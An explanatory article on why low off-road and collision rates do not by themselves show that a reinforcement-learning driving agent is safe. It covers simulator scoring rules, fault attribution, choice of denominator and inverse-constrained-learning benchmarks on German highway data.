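# Off-road and collision rates as evidence that a reinforcement-learning driver is safe

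## Training a driving agent by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves at a task by attempting it many times and receiving a score for what it does. Driving programs train almost entirely in simulation, because they learn partly by crashing, which would be dangerous on a public road. Researchers then test the finished driver, again mostly in simulation, and usually report two numbers. The off-road rate is the share of scenes, agents or runs in which a vehicle touches or crosses the edge of the drivable area. The collision rate is the share in which a vehicle's outline overlaps another object's. Both are easy to compute, but low rates do not by themselves show that the driver is safe.

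### A nine-second drive

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, train agents on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded nine-second traffic scenes with maps. An agent starts where a real road user started and has to get within two metres of where that road user ended up. The human got there in nine seconds, so the agent should be able to as well. Ten times a second, the agent receives a description of what lies within 50 metres (road edges, lanes, the positions and speeds of other vehicles) and picks one of 7 accelerations and one of 13 steering angles. The *policy* is the function that turns each observation into an action, here a neural network with only about 50,000 adjustable numbers. An *episode* is one pass through a scene, at most 91 steps long.

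The *reward* is the number that the simulator returns after each step. An agent gets 1 for reaching its goal, loses 0.75 for a collision and loses 0.75 for leaving the road. Every other step gives 0. A crash does not end the episode, so an agent can be penalized more than once. At the start, the policy picks actions more or less at random, and the cars collide and leave the road. The learning algorithm then makes actions that led to more reward than expected a little more probable and the others a little less probable, and repeats this over a billion steps or more. If the policy slows down for a bend, it does so because slowing down has tended to increase its reward, not because anyone programmed it to.

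In this example, the same policy also drives the other cars, with up to 64 vehicles in a scene, each acting on its own view of the road. Training in which copies of one policy drive all or most of the vehicles is called *self-play*. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that self-play is appealing because the traffic improves along with the agent, so training gets harder without anyone having to design harder scenarios. The same idea produced superhuman players of chess and Go.

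Unlike a chess player, who only has to win, a driver also has to fit in with other people's habits. The same paper points out that an agent trained only to arrive safely may end up driving backwards, sliding sideways or keeping to the lane for oncoming traffic. If a population of copies all kept to the left in an American city, they could avoid each other and stay on the road, and their off-road and collision rates would both be zero.

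### Penalties and constraints

The 0.75 *penalty* in the example discourages collisions but doesn't rule them out. An agent that hits another car once and still reaches the goal gets 0.25, more than the 0 it would get for stopping safely short of the goal. The trained agents seldom crash because they can usually get the full 1 by going around the other car.

How much a collision matters to the agent depends on the size of the price, and one training set-up varies that size on purpose. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with a reward modelled on that of Gigaflow, an earlier and larger self-play project. Their agents earn 0.25 for each waypoint on the route. A collision costs C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1 that differs from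 agent to agent. At 10 metres per second, an agent with C = 1 loses as much in a crash as it gains from eight waypoints. With C = 0.05 the crash costs less than half a waypoint. Sisask and colleagues wanted a varied population of drivers to train against, and they got one: some avoid collisions at all costs, while others largely ignore them. (For testing they set C to its maximum.)

A *constraint* is a condition that the driver must respect whatever the reward, such as a minimum gap to the car in front. In *Position*, a paper about deep learning in general, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain that a constraint states a required level, whereas a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off. Lowering the coefficient relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is visibly a relaxation. Ramirez and colleagues also construct a simple problem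 in which no fixed coefficient gives the right answer, because every value leads to a solution that either breaks the limit or is far stricter than necessary and performs badly as a result.

The standard way to write a constraint into reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out compactly. Each step now yields a cost as well as a reward. Write π for the policy, R(π) for the total reward it can expect over an episode and C(π) for the total cost, both usually with later steps counting for somewhat less. The objective is then

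maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. The most common method of solving this replaces it with a single expression, R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), which the policy is trained to make as large as possible. The number λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, works as a penalty coefficient that adjusts itself: it rises while the expected cost is above d, and it falls, though never below zero, while there is room to spare. Nobody has to guess the right price for a collision, because training searches for the price at which the limit holds.

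Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and later steps count in full. C(π) is then the probability of a collision during a run. This is a *constraint violation rate*, the probability that a policy breaks a given constraint during a run. Setting d to 0.01 permits a collision in one run out of a hundred, so even the constrained version limits only an average. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects to the standard formulation because a bound on the total cost of a trajectory does not guarantee safety at each moment. Ramirez and colleagues also concede that a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new data.

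Some driving research uses the constrained form. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) adopts it on the grounds that shaping the reward gives no formal guarantee against catastrophe. The self-play drivers above are trained with only penalties and no limit d. Their collision rates result from the penalties their designers chose, and the only way to learn those rates is to run the finished policy and count the collisions.

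### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A driving policy can be tested in two ways. In an *open-loop* test, the car follows the path its human driver took in a recording, while the policy outputs where it would go at each moment. The score is the distance between the two paths. The policy's errors don't affect what it faces next, because the recording is fixed. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's actions move the car and so change what it faces next. A small steering error can then grow until the car is over the kerb, which is the kind of failure an off-road rate is meant to measure.

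Good open-loop results are weak evidence that a planner will do well in closed-loop tests. *Closing the Loop* (2025) cites several studies in which planners' open-loop performance did not reflect how they did once they were in control. The off-road and collision rates discussed here come from closed-loop tests.

Testing a car in a closed loop does not determine how other road users behave. Three kinds of surrounding traffic are commonly used, and the choice affects how to interpret a collision.

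With *log replay*, the other vehicles repeat the paths that human drivers took in the recording. These paths are realistic only while the tested car drives much as the human in its place did. If it brakes earlier, the car behind does not react and can hit it. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards learning-based planning* that the simulation quickly diverges from the recording in such cases. Researchers therefore often report *at-fault collisions* separately, those that a benchmark's rules attribute to the tested vehicle.

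The second kind of traffic reacts by rule. In 2000 Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM) to reproduce the patterns of congestion on German freeways. It computes a car's acceleration as

a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g/s)²],

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and g the gap the model aims for. The exponent δ governs how acceleration tails off near the desired speed. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up towards v₀. As the gap shrinks below g, the last term exceeds 1 and the car brakes.

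IDM models a single lane of traffic and doesn't cover steering, so benchmarks have to add it. IDM cars follow the centre of the lane in some simulators and their recorded path in others. They don't swerve or force their way in. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues argue in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) that traffic this predictable and cooperative makes tests artificially easy. That seems right for the cars, though IDM does remove the unrealistic rear-end collisions of log replay.

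Finally, the surrounding vehicles can be copies of the tested policy, as in self-play training. Copies react to the tested car, and they can steer as well as brake. They also share all its habits, including any that a human driver would find baffling. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues run this test mainly to check that training has converged and that the policy is self-consistent, and they use replays of human driving to check whether it has learned human conventions.

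### How the training became cheap

Five simulators recur in this research. CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) uses a commercial game engine to render towns, with weather and pedestrians, as a camera would record them. The nuPlan benchmark (Karnchanachari and colleagues) starts its tests from 1,282 hours of recorded driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Waymax (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) starts its simulations from scenes in the Waymo dataset and runs them on graphics processors and similar chips. GPUDrive (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) runs hundreds of such scenes in parallel and simulated the nine-second drives described above. PufferDrive is its successor, rebuilt for faster training.

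Reinforcement learning needs so much experience that simulator speed limits what it can do. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had to stop training their CARLA driver after 10 million steps, about 12 days of continuous driving, because realistic simulation took too much computation. Later simulators skip rendering images. They represent the world as rectangles moving among lines and give the policy positions and speeds directly. An early example, *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022), also took its scenes from Waymo recordings.

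*PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the speeds of three of these simulators on the same consumer graphics card. The speeds include time spent training the network, so GPUDrive's figure is far below the million steps per second it reaches in simulation alone.

| Simulator | Training steps per second | Time until agents reach 80% of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | 2,000 | about 48 hours |
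| GPUDrive | 50,000 | about 1.7 hours |
| PufferDrive | 320,000 | about 4 minutes |

At PufferDrive's rate, 10 million steps take about half a minute. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a new record of 1.3 million steps per second on a single server-grade processor, compared with 745,000 for PufferDrive on comparable hardware.

These savings make the simulation less realistic. A policy that receives exact positions cannot mistake a pedestrian for a shadow, so the test leaves out real accidents caused by perception errors. Traffic lights were still a planned feature when PufferDrive 2.0 was released, so that version could not test whether a car would run a red light.

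Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues trained agents for a day on one processor, then tested them in 10,000 scenes they hadn't encountered in training. In the average scene, 99.81% of agents reached their goal, 0.44% collided with something and 0.31% left the road. These results are striking, but they describe nine seconds of driving among copies of the same policy, with perfect knowledge of where the nearby cars are.

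## How simulators count off-road events and collisions

A simulator calculates a rate such as 0.44% by treating every vehicle as a rectangle and checking the rectangles for contact ten times a second. It then counts the vehicles or runs with any contact and divides that count by a total. Simulators differ at each of these steps, so the same driving can produce quite different rates.

### Rectangles and road edges

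Waymax has the simplest collision test. It represents each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian as a rectangle seen from above, with a position, heading, length and width. Two objects are in collision if their rectangles overlap at the same time step. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) gives the same definition of contact for nuPlan. The Waymax collision rate is the percentage of episodes in which the tested car overlaps another object in at least one time step (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, *EasyChauffeur*, 2024).

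For each episode, the simulator records only whether the car left the road and whether it hit something. A car that brushes a parked van at walking pace for a tenth of a second therefore adds as much to the collision rate as one that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h.

Treating cars as rectangles can also make a simulator count too many or too few collisions. Real cars have rounded corners, so two rectangles can overlap when the cars themselves would narrowly miss each other. Wing mirrors may stick out of the rectangle, so contact with them can go uncounted. A brief clip between two corners can also go uncounted if it happens between checks, since a car at 108 km/h moves three metres in that time.

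Leaving the road is harder to define than a collision, because the simulator needs a map that shows where the road ends. Waymax stores each road edge as a directed line of points with the road on its left, and counts any vehicle that isn't on that side as off-road. GPUDrive, which Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues used for their nine-second drives, counts an agent as off-road if it touches a road edge.

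nuPlan is more lenient. It measures how far the corners of the car's rectangle lie from the nearest drivable area, and *LLM-Assist* (2024) explains that it permits up to 0.3 metres, because the rectangle overestimates the size of the car. AlpaSim is a closed-loop simulator that Cho, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* to test driving models from NVIDIA and others. There, a car is off-road when its outline touches a road edge while not wholly inside the lane area.

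Each of these rules can miscount off-road events. Waymax's rule counts a driver who turns properly into a driveway as off-road if the map omits the driveway. nuPlan's corner test can miss a car that straddles the tip of a narrow traffic island, since all four corners may still be over asphalt. Its tolerance also lets a wheel mount the kerb without being counted. AlpaSim's lane condition avoids counting a car as off-road if it keeps to its lane where the map places the road edge too close, but it also misses a real departure where the mapped lane runs over the kerb.

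### Who caused the collision

Waymax counts every overlap that involves the tested car, whoever caused it. This is harsh under log replay, where the car behind doesn't brake to avoid it. nuPlan avoids this by counting only at-fault collisions. According to Karnchanachari and colleagues, the tested car is at fault if it hits something stationary, hits something in front of it, or touches a vehicle in the next lane while changing lanes. It is not at fault if it is hit from behind or while standing still. One at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian reduces the run's score to zero, while a single collision with an object such as a traffic cone halves it.

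A program that applies these rules needs numerical cut-offs for "in front" and "changing lanes". Distelzweig and colleagues count another vehicle as in front if it lies within a 60° cone ahead of the tested car, behind if it lies within a 30° sector at the rear, and at the side otherwise. The tested car is at fault for a side or rear contact only if it is changing lanes. The program treats the car as changing lanes when it overlaps at least two lanes and is drifting sideways by more than 0.3 metres relative to its heading.

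Other benchmarks have adapted the rules. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) extends Waymax with nuPlan's metrics but leaves out the drift, so a car that occupies more than one lane is at fault. *nuReasoning* (2026) also counts a car as at fault for side contacts when the car is outside the drivable area, and it doesn't count repeated contacts with the same object. AlpaSim counts the tested car as at fault for any contact at its front or side.

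| Benchmark | A car is off-road when | A collision counts when |
|---|---|---|
| Waymax | it is on the wrong side of a road edge | any two rectangles overlap |
| nuPlan | a corner is more than 0.3 m outside the drivable area | the car hits something stationary or in front, or touches a neighbour while changing lanes |
| V-Max | it leaves the drivable area, as in Waymax | as in Waymax; a separate at-fault rate covers front contacts, stationary vehicles and driving across two lanes |
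| AlpaSim | it touches a road edge and is not wholly inside the lane area | contact is at the front or side |

None of these fault rules depends on who had right of way. If a car runs a red light and crossing traffic hits it in the side, the collision isn't its fault under nuPlan's rule, because it was going straight and not changing lanes. (V-Max records red-light violations separately, but Waymax and nuPlan do not.) Under AlpaSim's rule the car would correctly be at fault, but so would a car that keeps to its lane when a neighbour swerves into it. In nuPlan and V-Max, a car that stops suddenly in the middle of a junction is not at fault once it is stationary. When another vehicle cuts in too closely for anyone to brake in time, the tested car is judged at fault because it hits the vehicle with its front.

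The choice can change which driver looks better. Charraut and colleagues tested several planners on scenes from the Waymo dataset with log replay, and report both counts as a percentage of runs:

| Driver | All collisions | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (soft actor-critic) | 1.74 | 1.17 |
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 4.70 | 1.11 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 7.81 | 5.57 |
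| Imitation of human drivers | 13.14 | 4.49 |

The soft actor-critic agent collides little more than a third as often as PDM when every collision counts, but equally often when only at-fault collisions count. The imitating driver has the highest overall collision rate of the four drivers but a lower at-fault rate than PPO. Slow driving probably explains much of this, since Charraut and colleagues name it as a common cause of rear-end collisions under log replay, and the imitating driver covered only 87% of the distance the human did.

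At-fault collisions seem the fairer measure under log replay. But a car that other cars keep hitting may well be driving badly, and the at-fault rate will not show this.

### When a run stops counting

V-Max ends a run as soon as the car collides, leaves the road or runs a red light, so the rates for the three failures should add up to the total failure rate. For the soft actor-critic agent they add up to 2.57%, and 97.44% of its runs have no failure, which makes 100% within rounding. A car that leaves the road and would have hit a wall a second later counts only as off-road. The off-road and collision rates are therefore not independent, since a policy that often leaves the road has fewer chances to collide.

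In AlpaSim, Cho and colleagues stop counting at the first collision of any kind, at the first off-road event, or when the car strays at least four metres from the human driver's path. A car that overtakes where the human stayed behind might stray that far, and any collision or off-road event after that would not count. They ran each of 913 scenes once, so a single event changes a rate by 0.11 percentage points.

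In Cornelisse and colleagues' GPUDrive runs, agents continue after a collision but disappear once they reach their goal. Xiao and colleagues similarly end a run when the car has safely covered more than 90% of its route. Under either rule, a driver that finishes sooner spends less time in traffic and so has less time in which to crash.

A percentage of runs also doesn't account for how long the runs were. Dividing the number of events by hours or kilometres corrects for this, but waiting at a junction adds time and so lowers the rate per hour without changing the rate per kilometre.

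### One result in several units

The 0.44% and 0.31% that Cornelisse and colleagues report are averages over test scenes, with each scene weighted equally. If one agent collides, the scene's collision rate is 50% with two agents but 10% with ten, so each collided agent raises the average more in scenes with fewer agents.

The alternative is to pool the agents from all scenes and calculate each rate once. The paper does this for its training results. It also recalculates the rates without vehicles that start within two metres of their goal, many of which only have to stay where they are.

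| How the rate is calculated | Collision | Off-road |
|---|---|---|
| Average over test scenes | 0.44% | 0.31% |
| Average over training scenes | 0.38% | 0.26% |
| All agents pooled (training) | 0.26% | 0.35% |
| Only agents that must drive more than 2 m | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Pooling the agents reverses the order of the two rates. The new rates are so close to the old ones in reverse order that the paper may have swapped them by mistake. The last row comes from a footnote to the training results and doesn't name the set of scenes, but it deserves the most weight. Cornelisse and colleagues call the rates that include stationary vehicles over-optimistic. A vehicle that begins at its goal has little chance to leave the road but still counts in the denominator.

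Something went wrong in 896 of 10,000 scenes, or about 9% (862 in the paper's discussion). This includes scenes where an agent only failed to arrive in time, but such agents are rare, making up 0.14% of agents in the average scene. The 9% is much higher than the rates above because each scene has many agents and, according to the paper, almost all the failed scenes contain a single failure.

To turn the rates into events per hour, suppose that every agent drives for the full nine seconds. An hour contains 400 such drives, so

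events per hour = 400 × rate.

A collision rate of 0.44% works out to 1.8 collisions per hour, or one every 34 minutes. A rate of 0.5% gives 2 per hour, or one every 30 minutes, which agrees with the paper's estimate of a crash "on the order of once every 30 minutes". The off-road rate of 0.31% works out to one event every 48 minutes, and 0.6% to one every 25. If collisions and off-road events never happen to the same agent, the two stricter rates (0.5% and 0.6%) add up to 4.4 events per hour, or one about every 14 minutes.

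The conversion depends on several assumptions:

- Agents disappear when they reach their goal, so most of them drive for less than nine seconds. If the typical drive lasted six, a rate of 0.5% would mean three collisions per hour.
- Each marked agent counts once, however many things it hits.
- When two agents collide, both get a mark. Each driver then has a collision every 30 minutes, but the number of separate crashes per hour of driving is closer to one than to two.
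- The average over scenes stands in for an average over driving time, although crowded scenes contain more driving.

None of these affects the order of magnitude. At an average speed of 30 km/h, one collision every 30 minutes is one every 15 kilometres, whereas human drivers travel many thousands of kilometres between collisions. Someone who wants to use the agents as background traffic might care more about the 9% of nine-second scenes that contain a failure, which is about one failure every 100 seconds somewhere in the simulated traffic.

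The choice of denominator also affects how the agents compare with other methods. Cornelisse and colleagues say their approach reduces collision and off-road rates at least fifteenfold compared with the best models that imitate recorded traffic. They cite collisions in 5–6% of scenarios and off-road events in 6–12% of cases for those models. Those figures are 11 to 14 times the agents' collision rate of 0.44% and 19 to 39 times their off-road rate of 0.31%. But if "5–6% of scenarios" means scenarios with at least one collision, it should be compared with some part of the 9%, and the advantage is much smaller. The imitating models also had a different task, which was to reproduce the variety of human driving rather than to reach a given point.

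Failures were more common on some kinds of road than on others. The 0.5% of scenes with the highest off-road rates involved unusual layouts such as roundabouts, tight corners, narrow lane entries and parking lots, where large vehicles had particular trouble. Roundabouts also made up 15% of the corresponding scenes for collisions. Other collisions happened at intersections, on fast highways and in crowds, where one agent has to let another pass. Agents with distant goals also did worse, apparently because the nine-second limit pushed them to squeeze through gaps.

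Across the failed scenes, the authors found almost no correlation between the off-road and collision rates (0.0135) and concluded that errors are spread across scenarios. I would expect a similar result whether or not that conclusion is true, because the calculation leaves out scenes with no failures, and nearly all the remaining scenes have just one.

### Replayed human drivers

Fu and colleagues tested Waymax's scoring program on a known case by sending the recorded car along the path its driver really took. The program recorded the car as off-road in 0.32% of runs and in collision in 0.61%. Sisask and colleagues list the same two figures as the human reference for their own tests.

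A drive in Waymax lasts eight seconds after the opening second of recording, so the human drivers' collision rate of 0.61% amounts to a crash about every 22 minutes. Real drivers don't crash that often. By this measure, the humans would also be worse than the self-play agents, which crash once every 30 minutes.

Fu and colleagues attribute the human figures to noise in the rectangles and the recordings. A rectangle that is slightly too wide, or turned a few degrees off, can overlap the car in the next lane even when the actual vehicles were well apart. If a road edge is half a metre out of place, the simulator can count a careful driver as off-road. Sisask and colleagues found cruder errors in their tests, including vehicles that appeared inside the tested car at the start of a scene. Some human drivers may also actually have clipped a kerb.

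The simulation itself adds a little to the human rates. When Fu and colleagues translated the human paths into a limited set of steering and acceleration commands, the rates rose to 0.41% off-road and 0.67% collision. They also used IDM traffic, which doesn't always go where the recorded traffic went. Charraut and colleagues point out that in Waymax's version, cars that stood still throughout a recording can set off in a straight line. IDM traffic is unlikely to be the main cause of the human collisions, because the human collision rate in V-Max is still 0.56% when all vehicles follow their recorded paths. Under the fault rules, the human is still at fault in 0.49% of runs.

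V-Max counts the human driver as off-road in 0.75% of runs, more than twice the Waymax figure, although both use recordings from the Waymo dataset. It also counts the human as running a red light in 0.61% of runs. Charraut and colleagues attribute all of these V-Max failures to errors in the data. Checking the human drives also exposed a fault in their first version of nuPlan's comfort test, which rated only 40% of the drives as comfortable. The share rose to 82% after they removed an unrealistic measure of jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes).

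Fu and colleagues describe the human rates as a lower bound for performance, but a trained policy can get below them. In V-Max, the soft actor-critic agent runs a red light in 0.09% of runs, compared with 0.61% for the human, and its off-road rate of 0.74% is level with the human one. This doesn't make it a better driver, because it receives the same faulty rectangles and road edges that the scoring program uses. It can learn to steer around an obstacle that exists only in the data and that the human driver, looking at the real street, never saw.

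Subtracting the human rate from a policy's rate would not remove the errors in the map and the rectangles, because a policy that takes a different path meets different errors. The human rates do show that differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between good policies may have as much to do with the map and the rectangles as with driving. Cornelisse and colleagues assume that human road users have rates near zero. Their policy's rates of 0.44% and 0.31% are about the size of the human rates in Waymax, although Waymax scores one car per scene and they average over all the cars. Some of their 896 failed scenes may therefore contain no driving error.

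### Collision rates without a road edge

Many papers on camera-based planners report a collision rate on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. That rate usually comes from an open-loop test and ignores road boundaries. It counts overlaps between the planned path and other road users, so a plan that crosses an empty pavement is not counted as a collision.

*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares about twenty planners on nuScenes in this way. Its table gives the distance from the human path and the collision rate at one, two and three seconds, but no off-road rate. UniAD, one of the better-known planners, has an average collision rate of 0.12%. That looks better than the self-play agents' 0.44%, but it covers at most three seconds of a plan that the car never carried out.

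Some recordings come without a map, so researchers can't calculate an off-road rate from them. Cho and colleagues ran open-loop tests on three sets of scenes and could calculate the rate for only one, a set of 512 high-risk scenes. In that set, 29% of the paths planned by Alpamayo-R1, an NVIDIA driving model, hit another road user within five seconds, and 38% crossed a road boundary.

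## Experiments in which the true rule is known

A recording of driving shows a crash as two overlapping rectangles, but it doesn't show whether a car was following too closely. It gives the gap, say 15 metres at 110 km/h, but whether that was too close depends on a rule that nobody has written down. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that human drivers settle on an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap according to the traffic, the weather, the rules of the road and social norms. Drivers also keep further back from trucks. Recordings of human driving therefore contain no labels for breaches of these rules, so a researcher measuring how often a policy breaks them has no *ground truth*, meaning a true constraint or outcome against which to check the measurement.

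An experimenter can invent a rule, hide it from the learning program and count how often the finished policy breaks it. Liu and colleagues did this with highway traffic. They measured rule-breaking and leaving the road separately, and the two don't always go together.

### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour the reward that would explain it. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* assumes the reward is known and infers what the demonstrator will not do to get more of it.

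The reward has to be known because behaviour alone is ambiguous. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that it is difficult to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. Someone who never drives faster than 40 metres per second may be keeping to a limit or may not be in a hurry. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that infinitely many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Even with a known reward, a constraint that forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do will always fit, so the usual methods look for the smallest constraint that explains the data.

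They represent the constraint by a *feasibility function* φ(s, a), a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how acceptable action a is in situation s. The feasibility of a whole run, φ(τ), is the product of the values at each step, so a single forbidden action brings it close to zero. The *maximum-entropy* model then gives each run the probability

p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) × φ(τ) / Z,

where r(τ) is the total reward of the run and Z is the sum of exp(r) × φ over all possible runs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under this model, demonstrators favour runs with a high reward, though not perfectly, and avoid forbidden ones.

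Suppose there are only two routes, with rewards of 2 and 1. If both are allowed, the model gives a demonstrator a 73% chance of taking the better one, so the probability that ten in a row take the worse one is about two in a million. If the better route is forbidden, that probability is 1. From ten such demonstrations, the method infers that the better route is forbidden, although none of them shows anyone using it or coming to harm there.

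Real driving has far too many possible runs to list, so the program alternates between two steps:

1. It trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible while respecting the current φ.
2. It raises φ for what the demonstrators did and lowers it for what the policy did. Formally, it follows the gradient of log φ on the demonstrations minus the gradient of log φ on the policy's own runs.

The two terms cancel where the policy and the demonstrators behave alike. On a highway, an early policy might drive at 45 metres per second because driving fast gets it there sooner. None of the demonstrators drive that fast, so φ falls for high speeds, and the next policy slows down. The process stops when the policy's runs resemble the demonstrations.

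The method's only evidence for a rule is reward that the demonstrators gave up, so it cannot detect a rule that they could obey without giving up any reward.

### Planted rules on German highways

HighD is a collection of drone recordings of traffic on German highways. Liu and colleagues divide it into 3,041 scenes of under 1,000 time steps each. For every run, the simulator picks a random scene and replaces one of the cars with the agent, while the other cars follow their recorded paths. The agent receives 76 numbers, such as its speed and its distance from nearby vehicles. It has to reach its destination in time without leaving the road or hitting anything.

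The rule built into the task is a maximum speed of 40 metres per second (144 km/h) in one version and a minimum gap of 20 metres to other cars in the other. Liu and colleagues train expert agents with the rule, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce it. They then record the experts' runs as demonstrations and by default keep only those without a violation. Recordings of human drivers would be unsuitable because nobody knows which limits those drivers were observing.

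The learners get the demonstrations and the reward but not the rule. The benchmark compares four methods:

- Binary Classifier Constraint Learning (BC2L) trains a classifier to tell the experts' runs from the learner's and uses it as the constraint.
- Generative Adversarial Constraint Learning (GACL) also learns to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, but adds the logarithm of the resulting score to the reward. As the score approaches 0, the penalty grows without limit.
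- Maximum Entropy Constraint Learning (MECL) uses the likelihood set out above.
- Variational Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (VICRL), which Liu and colleagues propose themselves, infers a probability distribution for φ instead of a single value.

For each method they report the constraint violation rate over the test runs and the average reward from runs without a violation.

| Method | Runs over 40 m/s | Reward (speed rule) | Runs with a gap under 20 m | Reward (gap rule) |
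|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 14% | −19.1 | 19% | −17.0 |
| BC2L | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| MECL | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| VICRL | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

None of the methods learned either rule reliably. Even the lowest violation rate was one run in seven. The violation rates are also imprecise, with standard deviations of 9 to 17 percentage points. The main text gives the number of test runs as 100 and the appendix as 50. GACL's advantage over VICRL is statistically significant for the gap rule but not for the speed rule. When Liu and colleagues used both rules at once, rewards fell considerably but violation rates hardly changed.

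### The method with the fewest violations

Of the four methods, GACL has the lowest violation rate for both rules but also by far the lowest reward. To explain this, Liu and colleagues compared collision, off-road and time-out rates during training, and found that GACL's off-road rate was significantly higher than the other methods'. They show the difference as curves and don't give a number.

One possible explanation is that GACL's runs ended early, when the car left the road, so it had less time to break the planted rule. Liu and colleagues never explicitly say that leaving the road ends a run, so this is an inference, but it fits their description of the task. Suppose a policy has a 1.5% chance of breaking the rule in any given second. Its chance of at least one violation is 26% over 20 seconds and 14% over 10 seconds. Halving the length of the runs would thus produce a difference about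 as large as the one between VICRL and GACL on the speed rule, even if both were equally likely to break the rule in any given second.

The spread of the rewards is consistent with this. GACL's rewards have a standard deviation of about 3, compared with 10 to 12 for the other methods, as one would expect if most of its runs failed in much the same way. Liu and colleagues don't report violations per second of driving or violations in only the runs that reach the destination, either of which would settle the question.

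A driver can also obey the gap rule by leaving the road. When Liu and colleagues tried larger minimum gaps of 40 and 60 metres, their experts, which knew the rule, learned to go off-road frequently to keep their distance. GACL may have learned to do the same with the 20-metre gap, but that wouldn't explain its low rate of speeding.

Liu and colleagues attribute GACL's results to the penalties. They think these results show that adding penalties directly to the reward can produce a policy that performs much worse. This is compatible with the other explanations, because a policy made worse by the penalties may well drive off the road early.

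GACL did not consistently respect constraints either. The benchmark also includes five simulated robots, each with a limit the researchers set on where it may go. GACL never broke the limit with three of the robots, but it did so in 42% of runs with a fourth and in every run with the fifth, a pole balanced on a cart.

### Objections to the planted rules

Liu and colleagues chose the thresholds by trial. They rejected speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second because the agent's car was already going faster at the start of many scenes, and so broke the rule before the agent had done anything. For the gap, they considered the common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which means 60 metres at the average HighD speed of about 30 metres per second. The experts couldn't keep such a gap and stay on the road, so the benchmark uses 20 metres. That is two-thirds of a second at the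 same speed, so a car can obey the rule throughout and still be tailgating by ordinary standards.

This matters little for comparing algorithms, because any rule will do as long as the researchers know it and obeying it reduces the reward. But it limits what we can infer about real driving from the percentages. A 31% violation rate for a 20-metre gap is very weak evidence of how often the same method would break the rules that human drivers follow.

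The planted rules also make a violation rate of zero unattainable, even for an expert that knows them. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), who used the same highway scenes in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the thresholds arbitrary and note that in some scenes the car breaks the rule from the start. Some part of each rate in the table above therefore comes from the scenes and not from the learner. The learners may be at a further disadvantage if the demonstrations include only the experts' runs without violations, because those runs come only from scenes in which the rule could be kept, while the test draws its scenes at random.

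The violation rate also doesn't show whether violations occur because the learner inferred the wrong rule or because its policy breaks a rule it inferred correctly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their training method doesn't guarantee that the policy will obey even a correctly inferred constraint.

Conversely, a policy can behave properly even when the inferred rule is wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this on maps of seven by seven squares, where they could compare the inferred forbidden area directly with the true one. Most of the methods produced policies that matched the expert's well, but the areas they inferred differed considerably from the true ones and were usually too large. On a highway, a learner that inferred too large a forbidden area might pass the test and then brake or swerve to avoid something harmless in a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover.

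Human demonstrators would add another difficulty, because people sometimes break their own rules. Liu and colleagues simulated this in the robot tests by including violations in 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations. The learners broke the rule more often as the share of demonstrations with violations rose. MECL performed best, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80%.

### Later methods on the same scenes

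Baert and colleagues replaced the maximum-entropy model with one based on causal entropy. The original model in effect treats a whole run as the driver's choice, including what the other cars did. This is a problem only when the surroundings are unpredictable, as they are in highway traffic. The causal version bases the probability of each action only on what the driver could have known at the time. The new method did much better than GACL, MECL and VICRL on both HighD tasks.

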